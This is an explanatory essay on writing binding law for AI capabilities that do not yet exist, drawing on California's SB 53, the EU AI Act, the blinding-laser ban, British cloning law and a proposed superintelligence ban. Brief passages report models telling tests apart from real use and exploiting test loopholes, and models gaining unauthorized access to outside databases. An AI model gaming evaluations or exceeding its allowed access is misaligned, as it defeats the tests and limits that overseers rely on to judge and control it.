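# Drafting binding law for capabilities that have not yet been built

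## What a law for an unbuilt capability has to contain

Anticipatory law is binding law for a technology or capability that nobody has yet built. In 1967, two years before anyone stood on the Moon, states agreed in the Outer Space Treaty that none of them could claim it. Lawmakers have also written rules in advance for human cloning, nuclear power, deep-seabed mining and deliberate cooling of the climate. Artificial intelligence now raises the same problem, because some of the capabilities that worry governments most, such as AI systems building better AI systems without human help, do not exist yet or exist only in part. A legislature that wants a rule in place when these capabilities arrive has to write it from a description.

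### Which instruments bind

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It binds everyone in the legislature's jurisdiction, whether or not they agreed to it, and courts enforce it. A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds the states that consent to it. A company normally has to follow a treaty's terms only once its own state has written them into domestic law.

A minister or an agency makes a delegated rule under authority that a statute grants. The rule is binding because the statute is, and a court can strike it down if it exceeds that authority. For example, New York's law on advanced AI models, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, allows a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to make rules, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

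A voluntary commitment is a promise that no court will enforce merely because someone made it. AI companies have made many, and twenty of them signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS. Some pledges take an if-then form, such as a promise that if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company will first make sure that users cannot easily get that help from it. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, the law professor Martin Skladany calls these pledges promising but insufficient, because they do not cover every company, carry no penalty and let each company decide in private how much safety is enough. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's law on advanced AI models, opens by stating that the major developers already publish safety frameworks, but that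 not all of them report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

A statute can also make a company's own promises enforceable. SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with its own safety framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The company chooses what goes into the framework and may change it later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The duty is therefore fairly soft, but it does prohibit the company from publishing one framework and following another.

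### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* gives the classic account of what goes wrong when lawmakers take the easier course of waiting until a technology exists before regulating it. Collingridge argued that controlling a technology requires both knowing that it does or will do harm and being able to change it, and that these conditions are seldom met at the same time. While a technology is young and easy to change, its social consequences "cannot be predicted" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). Once the harm is plain, the technology has become part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive.

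The second half of the dilemma has political as well as technical causes. People and institutions come to depend on a technology, and *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that groups with an interest in its survival form around it and obstruct control. This process is already under way with AI. At least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week by February 2026, when Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's: a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

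To get around this dilemma, Skladany proposes that legislatures pass laws now that stay mostly dormant and take effect automatically as AI systems grow more powerful or as their effects on society appear. This solves half the dilemma, because legislators vote while the technology is still easy to steer. It helps much less with the other half, because drafters still do not know what the harm will look like but must describe it precisely enough for a court to apply the law years later. Skladany points out that legislators can amend the text as they learn, but by then the interested groups may have formed.

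### Six parts of a clause

A law that waits for an event needs a definition, a trigger, a stage at which duties begin, a consequence, a decision-maker and a clock. A short invented clause can hold them all:

> A "self-improving system" is an AI system that can develop a more capable successor with little or no human input. If the Commissioner finds from test results that a developer has such a system, the developer shall obtain a license from the Commissioner before training the system further or using it internally. This section expires five years after it comes into force unless the legislature renews it.

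The table sets this clause beside California's statute, which covers models that companies have already built as well as their successors.

| Part | The invented clause | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition: what the law covers | A "self-improving system" | A "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model whose training took more than a set amount of computation |
| Trigger: the fact or finding that switches the law on | The Commissioner's finding | Crossing that amount; for the heavier duties, annual revenue above $500 million as well |
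| Stage: when duties begin | Before further training or internal use | At release, for a public report on the model; during internal use, for summaries of risk to the state |
| Consequence: what the law then does | The developer needs a license | The developer must publish and report, and risks a civil penalty |
| Decision-maker: who applies or changes it | The Commissioner applies it; the legislature renews it | The Attorney General sues; the legislature alone can change the definitions, on yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
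| Clock: when the law lapses or comes up for review | Expiry after five years | Yearly review, with the first due by January 1, 2027, and no expiry |

California's statute uses the amount of computation as both definition and trigger. Computation is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for the danger of the model, which is hard to measure. The invented clause instead has a capability trigger, which depends on what a system can do. The California statute also addresses capability indirectly, by requiring each large developer to describe its own thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

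The invented clause has all six parts but would still work badly, because of choices made within the parts or the way two of them fit together. Nothing in it obliges a developer to run the tests, so the Commissioner might never have any results to make a finding on. Lawyers would dispute the meaning of "more capable" and "little" human input. The license requirement would also apply late, because tests can find an ability only in a system that already has it, so someone will have built that system before the trigger fires. And the five years could run out before the trigger fires, in which case the section would lapse without ever having applied to anyone.

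The consequence has been the hardest part to get past legislators and governors. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, included duties on the full shutdown of dangerous models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS found no such duty in any of the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before final passage. Opponents will treat a strong consequence as a present burden even if the event that triggers it may never happen.

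### Terms from AI

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, usually in stages. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. Developers then refine the model in post-training. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

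Inference is running a trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. It uses computation but does not change the model's weights. A developer can often get better answers by having the model work through more intermediate steps before it replies, which takes more computation. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in ability increasingly come from post-training and from this extra computation at inference, though larger training runs still help. A law based only on pretraining would therefore miss a growing share of what makes a model capable.

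Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations, counted over the whole of training regardless of how fast the machine runs. This total is easy to confuse with operations per second, which measure a machine's speed, and CSIS's comparison of the state bills mistakenly defines the unit that way.

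A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, for instance whether it can break into a computer network or give useful help to someone making a pathogen. The weaknesses of these tests matter for any law that relies on them. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous ability could go undetected until after release.

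"Frontier model" loosely means one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Statutes need a stricter definition, which may stop matching the most capable models as the technology advances. The California Legislature anticipated this and told the Department of Technology to advise each year on whether the definition still fits. It also recorded in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

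Under the state laws, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to outsiders, other than those mainly helping to develop or evaluate it. Internal use is the developer's own use of a model it has not released. The distinction matters for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human input, because a company could do this internally for a long time. Bengio and colleagues give AI that speeds up AI research as one way progress could accelerate dramatically before 2030. SB 53 does not mention recursive self-improvement, but it covers a model that evades its developer's control, and it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

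### Binding AI law in December 2026

Binding law written for the most advanced AI models comes mainly from the European Union and three American states. The EU's AI Act dates from 2024 and applies in stages. According to CSIS, it covers more models and more kinds of danger than any state law, and regulators can designate a smaller model directly if it poses a systemic risk. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York and Illinois have each enacted a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, then in March 2026 signed the final version, which repealed and replaced the earlier text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026, and many of its duties begin only in 2028, according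 to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three states require safety frameworks, public disclosure and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls these requirements the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Illinois goes further than the other two on outside checks. The engrossed bill, a version from before final passage, requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

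The United States has no general federal statute on AI. In September 2026, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without consensus and a president opposed to regulation. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the midterm elections had almost gone. The executive branch has relied on its existing powers. An executive order in June set up a voluntary scheme for government access to models before release, and on June 12 a short-lived export control directive cut off non-U.S. citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The directive was binding, but it rested on powers over exports rather than on a statute about AI. Federal law could also displace state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it, and in March 2026 the White House recommended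 that Congress pass a light national law that would preempt existing and future state AI laws.

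## Deciding whether to legislate now or wait

A drafter with a sound clause may still not know whether to put it to the legislature before the capability exists. The arguments for legislating now and for waiting are old. AI changes their weight mainly by shortening the time between the first sign of a capability and its arrival.

### The case for acting early

A restriction meets the least resistance before anyone depends on the technology, as the early internet shows. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) traces the internet's lasting security problems to choices engineers made when the network served a small, trusted community. Researchers were already proposing better security in 1976. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised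 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. A court convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, but the conviction did not fix the flaws. By the time private companies and the public relied on the network, it was too late to secure its foundations.

A later law also cannot undo some harms. Legislators can respond to faulty products by tightening the rules for the next batch, but they cannot recall a pathogen or model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that looking ahead is most worthwhile when progress is rapid, discoveries reach the public quickly, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and someone has the means to influence them. The essay treats how quickly AI reaches the public as contentious, because new technologies often take years to spread. But a company can deliver a new AI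 model to billions of people through a software update, so in some fields there may be almost no delay.

### Legislative time and warning time

Another reason to act early is that it may take longer to get from proposing a law to enforcing it than from the first credible sign of a capability to the day it can do harm. If so, a legislature that waits for that sign will not have an enforceable law in time. A drafter can roughly estimate both periods.

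The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its power to enforce the Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began about 63 months later, in August 2026. Drafting and negotiation took the first 39 months, until the Act came into force in August 2024. Legislators added the other 24 so that companies and regulators could prepare, with the duties themselves beginning in August 2025. California moved faster, with about 15 months between the veto of SB 1047 and the day SB 53 took effect.

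Warning of a new AI capability can be much shorter than the time needed to legislate. In late February 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model might need stronger safeguards. At the time it required these for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By May, Bommasani and colleagues report, Anthropic had added the safeguards to its new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out the need for them. The warning lasted three months, about a twentieth of the time the EU took to legislate and a fifth of the time California took.

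Models also follow one another quickly. A company that released a new one every three months, the gap between Claude Opus 4 and the model that prompted the warning, would release 21 models in the EU's 63 months. This may overstate the problem, since some releases are modest updates that need no new law. Still, a legislature that starts work when it sees a dangerous model will probably finish several generations later.

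One advantage of the EU's slowness was that legislators had time to add separate rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission's 2021 proposal lacked. If they had finished in a year, the AI Act might not have covered the models that now cause most concern.

### The case for waiting

In *Law Proofing the Future* (Harvard Journal on Legislation, 2026), the law professor Gregory Dickinson argues that legislators cannot know enough to write good rules for a new technology. He takes the argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among millions of people and that much of it is never put into words. Dickinson points out that scientists still cannot say whether moderate drinking is good or bad for people, after at least a century of interest in the question. By this reasoning, a legislature that regulates generative AI today is writing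 a guess into law.

Dickinson's main example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the statute under which Morris was convicted. Congress wrote it with break-ins to government computers in mind, and made it an offense to "exceed authorized access". In 1996 Congress extended the act to practically every machine on the internet. Once ordinary employees had computers, prosecutors could argue that someone who broke an employer's computer policy had committed a federal crime. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. The example is good evidence that a bad phrase can survive for 35 years, but weaker evidence against legislating early, because a later amendment caused much of the harm.

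Early rules can also deprive the public of benefits without anyone noticing. Dickinson draws a comparison with the US Food and Drug Administration, which takes the blame if it approves a harmful drug but seldom hears from patients who never received a good one. Its staff therefore have reason to be too cautious. Large companies can help shape new rules and can afford to follow them, while small ones may have to leave the market. The social network Bluesky, for instance, stopped operating in Mississippi because of the state's age-verification law.

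In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, a shorter piece for Lawfare, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue against AI statutes in particular. They object that legislators have focused on the amount of computation used in training, a measure that may be a poor guide to harm and will eventually cover many more models than legislators intended. Such a law tends to stay in place because businesses organize themselves around it. It may also achieve little, because if a legislature requires audits without paying for experts who can judge them, companies produce paperwork and nobody learns much. Dickinson and Frazier cite the environmental impact statements that US federal law requires, which may cost $250,000 to $2 million each, although the government has little information on whether they are worth the money.

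Their alternative is the general law that courts already apply. When ChatGPT falsely stated that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery, the mayor could turn to ordinary defamation law. If a self-driving car crashes and nobody can find the fault in its software, a court can shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer. This approach works well when a harm has an identifiable victim and the company can pay the damages, but badly for a catastrophe, because a lawsuit comes after the event and a company cannot pay more than it has. Dickinson and Frazier accept that truly novel, systemic risks may call for narrow, temporary statutes.

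### Laws that switch themselves on

In the Harvard JOLT Digest, Skladany proposes several forms of dormant, or contingent, law. The simplest laws have a single trigger, as with a ban that begins when models reach a chosen benchmark. Others impose duties that grow as models become more powerful. Where nobody knows whether AI will do harm or good, a law can set out different measures for each outcome. It could provide extra unemployment benefits or raise taxes on the rich if AI destroys jobs, and give workers better sick leave and cut company subsidies if AI creates them.

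The branching design partly solves the knowledge problem, since legislators need not predict which future will arrive. But they must still choose what to measure, and a law triggered by rising unemployment could take effect because of a recession that has nothing to do with AI. Drafters can also easily slip back into guessing, as some of Skladany's own examples show. One would require AI models to give less than optimal answers as they grow more powerful, to reduce the danger of a model pursuing a goal too literally. That would write an untested safety technique into law, which is the mistake Dickinson warns against. Contingent law is safer when it prescribes a result, such as keeping a dangerous tool away from untrained users, and leaves the method open.

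The proposal does better on lost benefits. A dormant duty imposes little burden until it is triggered, and Skladany adds that companies can plan around it because they know in advance what will happen and when. The proposal also shortens the legislative delay after a warning. Had the EU passed a dormant version of its rules in advance, the 39 months of drafting and negotiation would have been over before the warning came, and regulators could have hired staff while the rules were dormant.

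Making a law contingent does not by itself prevent it from being symbolic. Somebody has to watch for the trigger, perhaps for years, with no cases to bring in the meantime. Dickinson and Frazier suggest a "sunrise clause", under which a law takes effect only when conditions are met, such as an agency having the expertise to enforce it. This is itself a kind of contingent law, so the two camps are closer than their titles suggest. But opponents who lost the vote could stop the law from taking effect by refusing the agency a budget. A safer clause would fund the agency at once and make only the duties on companies depend on the conditions.

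### Legislating for evidence

Legislators face an evidence dilemma because they must choose between acting on thin evidence and risking waiting too long. The dilemma is hardest when capabilities improve suddenly, since it may be impossible to reduce the harm by the time stronger evidence arrives. Bommasani and colleagues reply that evidence includes more than past harm. People can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without seeing one explode, and legislators can likewise predict harm from simulations, tests and the history of similar technologies.

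They also recommend a middle course between regulating on a guess and waiting, which is to pass a law whose first purpose is to produce evidence. Such a law can require companies to publish what they know about their models' risks, report serious incidents and give outside researchers access, and it can protect employees who speak up. Requiring disclosure matters because the companies hold most of the evidence. Tobacco manufacturers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they kept stressing the uncertainty in public. Much of what they knew came out only through lawsuits, after decades of avoidable illness.

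Under California's SB 53, companies disclose the evidence behind their safety practices and government bodies have power to check it, according to Singer and colleagues (2026) in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*. They note that risks that had been hypothetical were documented in the year after the law passed, when models exploited unknown flaws in software and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

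If the danger an evidence law addresses never appears, companies have lost only some staff time, and the public has learned something about the technology. The objection about unread paperwork still applies, so the legislature has to pay for people who can understand the reports. The evidence also helps only if there is time to act on it. A legislature that gets three months' warning but needs 15 months to respond will have a good record of what went wrong, but will act too late to prevent it. For fast-moving capabilities, a drafter should therefore attach a dormant duty to the reporting rule, so that the evidence can trigger a response without a second vote.

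### The ban on blinding lasers

In Vienna on October 13, 1995, states banned a weapon that was about to go on sale by adding the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons to a 1980 convention on conventional weapons. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), a history by a lawyer who took part for the International Committee of the Red Cross, calls it the first ban on a weapon before battlefield use since states outlawed exploding bullets in 1868. The 1899 Hague declaration against bombing from balloons may also qualify. Britain had put a dazzling laser on warships in the early 1980s and later withdrawn it, so the 1995 ban came before wide deployment but after some limited use on ships.

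Article 1 prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. It also bans states from transferring these weapons to anyone. Article 2 requires states to take all feasible precautions, including training, to avoid permanently blinding people with other lasers.

The protocol still allows states to produce and stockpile the weapons, and it has no procedure for checking compliance. Article 3 exempts blinding that is a side effect of legitimate military use, including the use of lasers against optical equipment. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reported at the time that humanitarian groups saw this as a loophole. A laser aimed at a pair of binoculars blinds the person holding them without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could call such an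 injury a side effect, but the text does not settle the point.

Agreement on blinding laser weapons took nine years. When Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 on what the lasers would do to eyes, how blindness compared with other war injuries, and whether existing law covered the weapons. By January 1995, twenty-five countries supported a protocol, and only the United States opposed any protocol.

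That spring the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser at an arms fair. Its leaflet listed injuring an enemy's eyes among the laser's main uses. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted system that could blind at up to a kilometer. Governments that had been indifferent now saw that the weapons were real and would spread. In May the campaign group Human Rights Watch published details of the American programs, and members of Congress pressed for a ban. On September 1 the Pentagon changed its policy and backed negotiations.

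States could accept the ban because they had to give up little. Their armies relied on lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and the wording protected those uses. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident would face war crimes charges, so negotiators placed the duty of precaution on states. Ten countries wanted to ban production as well, but four objected that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them.

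The results were good for such a thin text. Citing the talks in Vienna, the Pentagon announced the day before states adopted the protocol that it was cancelling the Army's laser, and Norinco appears to have withdrawn its own. The protocol came into force on July 30, 1998. The United Nations' official status list, *Protocole relatif aux armes à laser aveuglantes*, shows 111 parties, including China, Russia and, since 2009, the United States.

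According to a blog post from the ICRC (2019), the best moment for a ban is "viability", when a battle-ready version is imminent. The danger is then concrete enough to move governments, and they still have a short time to act. In Vienna, states could act in that time because the research was finished and they had a draft to consider. The precedent fits AI less well in another respect. Armies could give up blinding lasers and keep the lasers they valued, whereas the same general-purpose model may help one user find a software flaw to repair and another find one to attack.

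### A test for the drafter

Four questions will settle most cases:

1. **Could a court or a later statute repair the harm?** If so, general law can probably do the job, and the drafter can wait.
2. **Is the likely warning shorter than the time needed to pass a law and bring it into force?** If it is longer, prepare a draft and hold it until the capability is close.
3. **Can the drafter describe the capability without catching useful things beside it?** If not, begin with a law that produces evidence.
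4. **Will someone have the staff, money and access to apply the rule when it switches on?** If not, fund that body in the same bill.

The case for legislating now is strongest when the answer to the first question is no and the answers to the others are yes. For AI systems that build their own successors, the first two answers favor acting now, but the third is uncertain. A first statute could require companies to report how much of their AI research runs without people, and have any heavier duties take effect only once those reports justify them.

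## Defining something that does not exist yet

A drafter who decides to act early must then define what the law covers. A definition by technique names a method, such as moving the nucleus of one cell into another. A definition by result names what the method produces, such as a cloned child or a machine that outperforms people. A definition by purpose depends on what the maker is trying to achieve. Britain's first law on human cloning defined cloning by technique, and within seven years scientists had found a technique that its drafters had not described.

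### What each kind of definition misses

Courts find technique the easiest of the three to apply, because a witness can describe what happened in the laboratory. But a definition by technique fails as soon as someone achieves the same result with a different technique. For instance, a ban on training any AI model above a certain size would miss a system that a company assembled from many smaller models. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher (2025) proposes a treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at almost everything, and accepts that new ways of developing AI could make the treaty less effective.

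A law that names the result closes that gap, because it applies whatever method is used. But nobody can be sure of a result until it has happened, and with a dangerous capability that may be too late. Some results, unlike the existence of a cloned child, also come in degrees. A machine can outperform a tenth of people or all of them, at one task or at thousands.

Defining a banned technology by its purpose lets a law leave useful things alone. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, for example, covered only weapons "specifically designed" to blind. This approach works if the maker's aim is visible in the product. A general-purpose AI model has no single purpose, and it may acquire abilities that its developer never sought, so a law against AI "intended" to escape human control would apply to almost nobody. The approach also works poorly when one object has two possible uses. Researchers wanted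 cloned human embryos as a source of cells for treating disease, but a doctor could have placed the same embryo in a womb.

### How British law missed Dolly the sheep

After the birth of the first test-tube baby in 1978, the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to study the ethics of the new science. Parliament followed most of its advice in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. The Act required anyone creating or using a human embryo outside the body to have a license from a new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, and made it a crime to work without one.

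Progress Educational Trust's *Never mind the law on cloning* sets out the two provisions of the Act that later caused trouble. Section 1 defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Section 3 prohibited the Authority from licensing anyone to replace the nucleus of an embryo's cell with a nucleus from elsewhere, which was the cloning technique the drafters foresaw and meant to outlaw.

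In 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, by a different method. They put the nucleus of an adult sheep's cell into an unfertilized egg whose own nucleus they had removed, a technique called cell nuclear replacement. Because the scientists started with an egg and not an embryo, section 3 did not forbid the method. And because no sperm had fertilized the egg, whatever grew from it would not be an embryo under a literal reading of section 1. The Act would then not apply to human cloning by this method.

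The government knew of the difficulty. In *HL Deb 26 November 2001 vol 629 cc10-60* (2001), Hansard's official record of a House of Lords debate, the health minister Lord Hunt said that lawyers had advised the government in 1997 that a court would look to the purpose of the Act as well as its words. Baroness Knight, an opponent of the government, reminded the House that a former Attorney-General, a former chairman of the Bar and a member of the Authority had all warned that the Act did not cover cloned embryos. Ministers had promised to ban reproductive cloning and could have amended one sentence at any time between 1997 and 2001, but they chose to rely on their lawyers' advice.

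The ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion group, then took the government to court. On November 15, 2001, Mr Justice Crane held in the High Court that the Act did not regulate embryos created without fertilization. He thought the government had a "powerful case" but followed the Act's literal wording. The ruling meant that anyone in Britain could create a cloned human embryo without a license, for research or to produce a child. An Italian doctor, Severino Antinori, was already talking about cloning a baby.

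### The 2001 Act

Lord Hunt introduced a bill in the House of Lords 11 days after the judgment. It became law as the Human Reproductive Cloning Act on December 4, less than three weeks after the judgment. The Act made it an offense, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman a human embryo created by any means other than fertilization.

The words "cloning" and "cell nuclear replacement" do not appear in the offense. Lord Hunt explained that such terms mean different things to different people in a field that is developing rapidly. A court has to ask only whether the embryo was created by fertilization. A doctor may implant an embryo created that way under a license from the Authority, but nobody may implant one created by any other means.

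The drafters still defined the ban by technique, but they named the one method they accepted instead of the methods they prohibited, so the ban covered any other method that scientists might invent later. The law also did not require proof of anyone's purpose. A researcher and a would-be cloner may do exactly the same things until one of them puts the embryo into a woman, which is when the offense begins. The government could therefore leave medical research alone, although many opponents, including Baroness Knight, held that all cloning of embryos was wrong. The same disagreement later divided states in the United Nations talks on cloning.

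The bill was drafted in haste and had gaps as a result. Baroness Knight pointed out that it did not stop anyone from implanting a cloned embryo in an animal or an artificial womb, or from exporting one. She also doubted that it covered an embryo made by fusing a human cell with an animal's egg, because no court had decided whether such a hybrid was human. In the House of Commons, the MP Simon Thomas asked about cloning outside a woman's body, or even in a man's body in 10 or 20 years. According to Hansard's *Human Reproductive Cloning Bill*, the minister, Hazel Blears, replied that she was "trying to plug a legal loophole". Her answer was reasonable for an emergency, since a woman's womb was then the only place where a cloned embryo could have become a child. But the critics had found the bill's weak point, which was that the drafters had left the method of creating the embryo open-ended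 while keeping the words "human" and "woman" fixed.

Lawyers kept arguing over the 1990 Act for years, next about hybrids of human and animal material, according to the Select Committee on Science and Technology's *Fifth Report*. An earlier committee report, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *UK Parliament Science and Technology Committee Report on Human Reproductive Technologies*, called the attempt to define an embryo "counter-productive" and recommended that Parliament instead specify which embryos doctors could implant. Parliament did so in 2008, when it replaced the 2001 Act with a rule that only a "permitted" embryo may be placed in a woman. It also let ministers widen the category, which they later did to allow mitochondrial donation.

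A list of permitted things works well when the drafter knows normal practice, as with fertilization. Writing one for AI would be much harder, because useful new methods appear every month and the list would soon prohibit most of them.

### How far a court will stretch old words

While Parliament was closing the gap, the government appealed. It won in the Court of Appeal in January 2002 and in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, on March 13, 2003. The five judges reasoned, according to the case digest *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, that "where fertilisation is complete" described the embryos Parliament had in mind and did not exclude others. The phrase fixed when protection began. Parliament had aimed to protect live human embryos outside the body, and these included embryos made by Dolly's method.

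*Quintavalle and the purposive approach* (Howells, 2010) explains that the judges took their test from Lord Wilberforce's dissent in a 1981 case about nurses and a new method of abortion. Under this test, a court may apply an old law to a new thing if it is of the same kind as the things the legislature was dealing with, or if the law has a clear purpose that only the extension can fulfill. Lord Wilberforce added that courts should hesitate if the legislature meant the law to be narrow, and should hesitate much more if the new thing differs in kind or scale. They may never fill a gap by guessing what the legislature would have done. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading judgment in 2003, used the example of an old Act about dogs, which can cover an animal that people only later came to regard as a dog but cannot cover cats.

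The test extended the 1990 Act's general definition of an embryo to the new technique, but not the specific ban that Parliament had written to stop cloning. The Alliance's second argument, listed among the issues in ICLR's *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003), was that if the Act did cover cloned embryos, section 3 prohibited the Authority from licensing them. The judges rejected this too, because section 3 concerned the cells of an embryo and Dolly's method used an egg.

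Bruno Quintavalle, the Alliance's leader, criticized the ruling in *Shoddy judgement from Law Lords*, published by the Progress Educational Trust. Lord Bingham had assumed that Parliament did not know in 1990 that an embryo could exist without fertilization. Quintavalle replied that the Warnock report of 1984 and the debates on the bill had both discussed nuclear replacement, so Parliament must have chosen the word "fertilisation" deliberately. The wording of section 3 counts somewhat against this, since it describes a procedure on an embryo, which the Act defined as something already fertilized. Still, under the test, the more evidence there is that legislators considered a technology and left it out, the weaker the argument that they would have wanted it included. A legislature that studies future AI carefully but names only some of it could therefore make its law harder to extend.

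Criminal law sets a tighter limit, because people should be able to find out what is a crime before they do it. If a criminal provision is truly ambiguous, courts in Britain and the United States lean toward the defendant. Courts do still read some offenses broadly. The Quintavalle ruling widened one, since creating an embryo without a license was a crime, though nobody was on trial. In 2005 the Law Lords held that a ban on belonging to the IRA covered the Real IRA, a splinter group that the statute did not name. But the US Supreme Court read the words "exceed authorized access" narrowly in 2021, and an American drafter would be unwise to count on a broad reading of a criminal provision.

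Courts cannot interpret a numerical threshold broadly. If a statute covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a judge cannot apply it to a model trained with half as many, however dangerous the model is. Drafters can help courts apply a law to new techniques by stating its purpose in the text and making clear that any techniques it names are only examples.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

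On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, a technology that has not yet been built. They had announced the bill on September 3, before publishing its text, with a one-page summary titled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The summary defines artificial superintelligence in two ways.

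The first part of the definition covers a system whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or which someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second part covers a system able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. Both parts define a system by what it can do, so a developer could not escape the ban by inventing a new way to train models.

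Reports of the introduced text describe a higher bar for performance. Stan (2026) writes in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a system would have to beat humans in most domains or tasks, while the Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Dropping the word "match" matters because researchers usually call a system that merely equals people artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and reserve "superintelligence" for something beyond it.

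The bill also bans any system that displays even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article that quotes the text, explains that this means any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. These include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for internal use.

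Stan reports that, alongside the permanent ban, the bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

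A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what they call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. According to Reason, the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations, so prosecutors would not have to show that anyone meant to break the law. In American criminal law, recklessness generally means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk.

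### Whether the ban would cover existing models

The phrase "match or exceed human cognitive performance" could refer to the performance of an average adult, a trained professional or the best specialist alive. The definition also leaves open how many domains make a broad range, and whether a system that succeeds on its third attempt has matched a person who succeeds on the first. Whether the leading models available in December 2026 meet the definition depends almost entirely on how a court fills these gaps.

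| How a court might read the definition | Would the leading models of December 2026 qualify? |
|---|---|
| Equal to an average adult across many kinds of written work | Almost certainly |
| Equal to a trained professional across many kinds of desk work | Arguably: they often finish software tasks that take a professional a day, but they are less dependable elsewhere |
| Better than an average adult in most domains, including sight and physical tasks | Doubtful |
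| Better than the best specialists in most domains | No, though they are in some fields |

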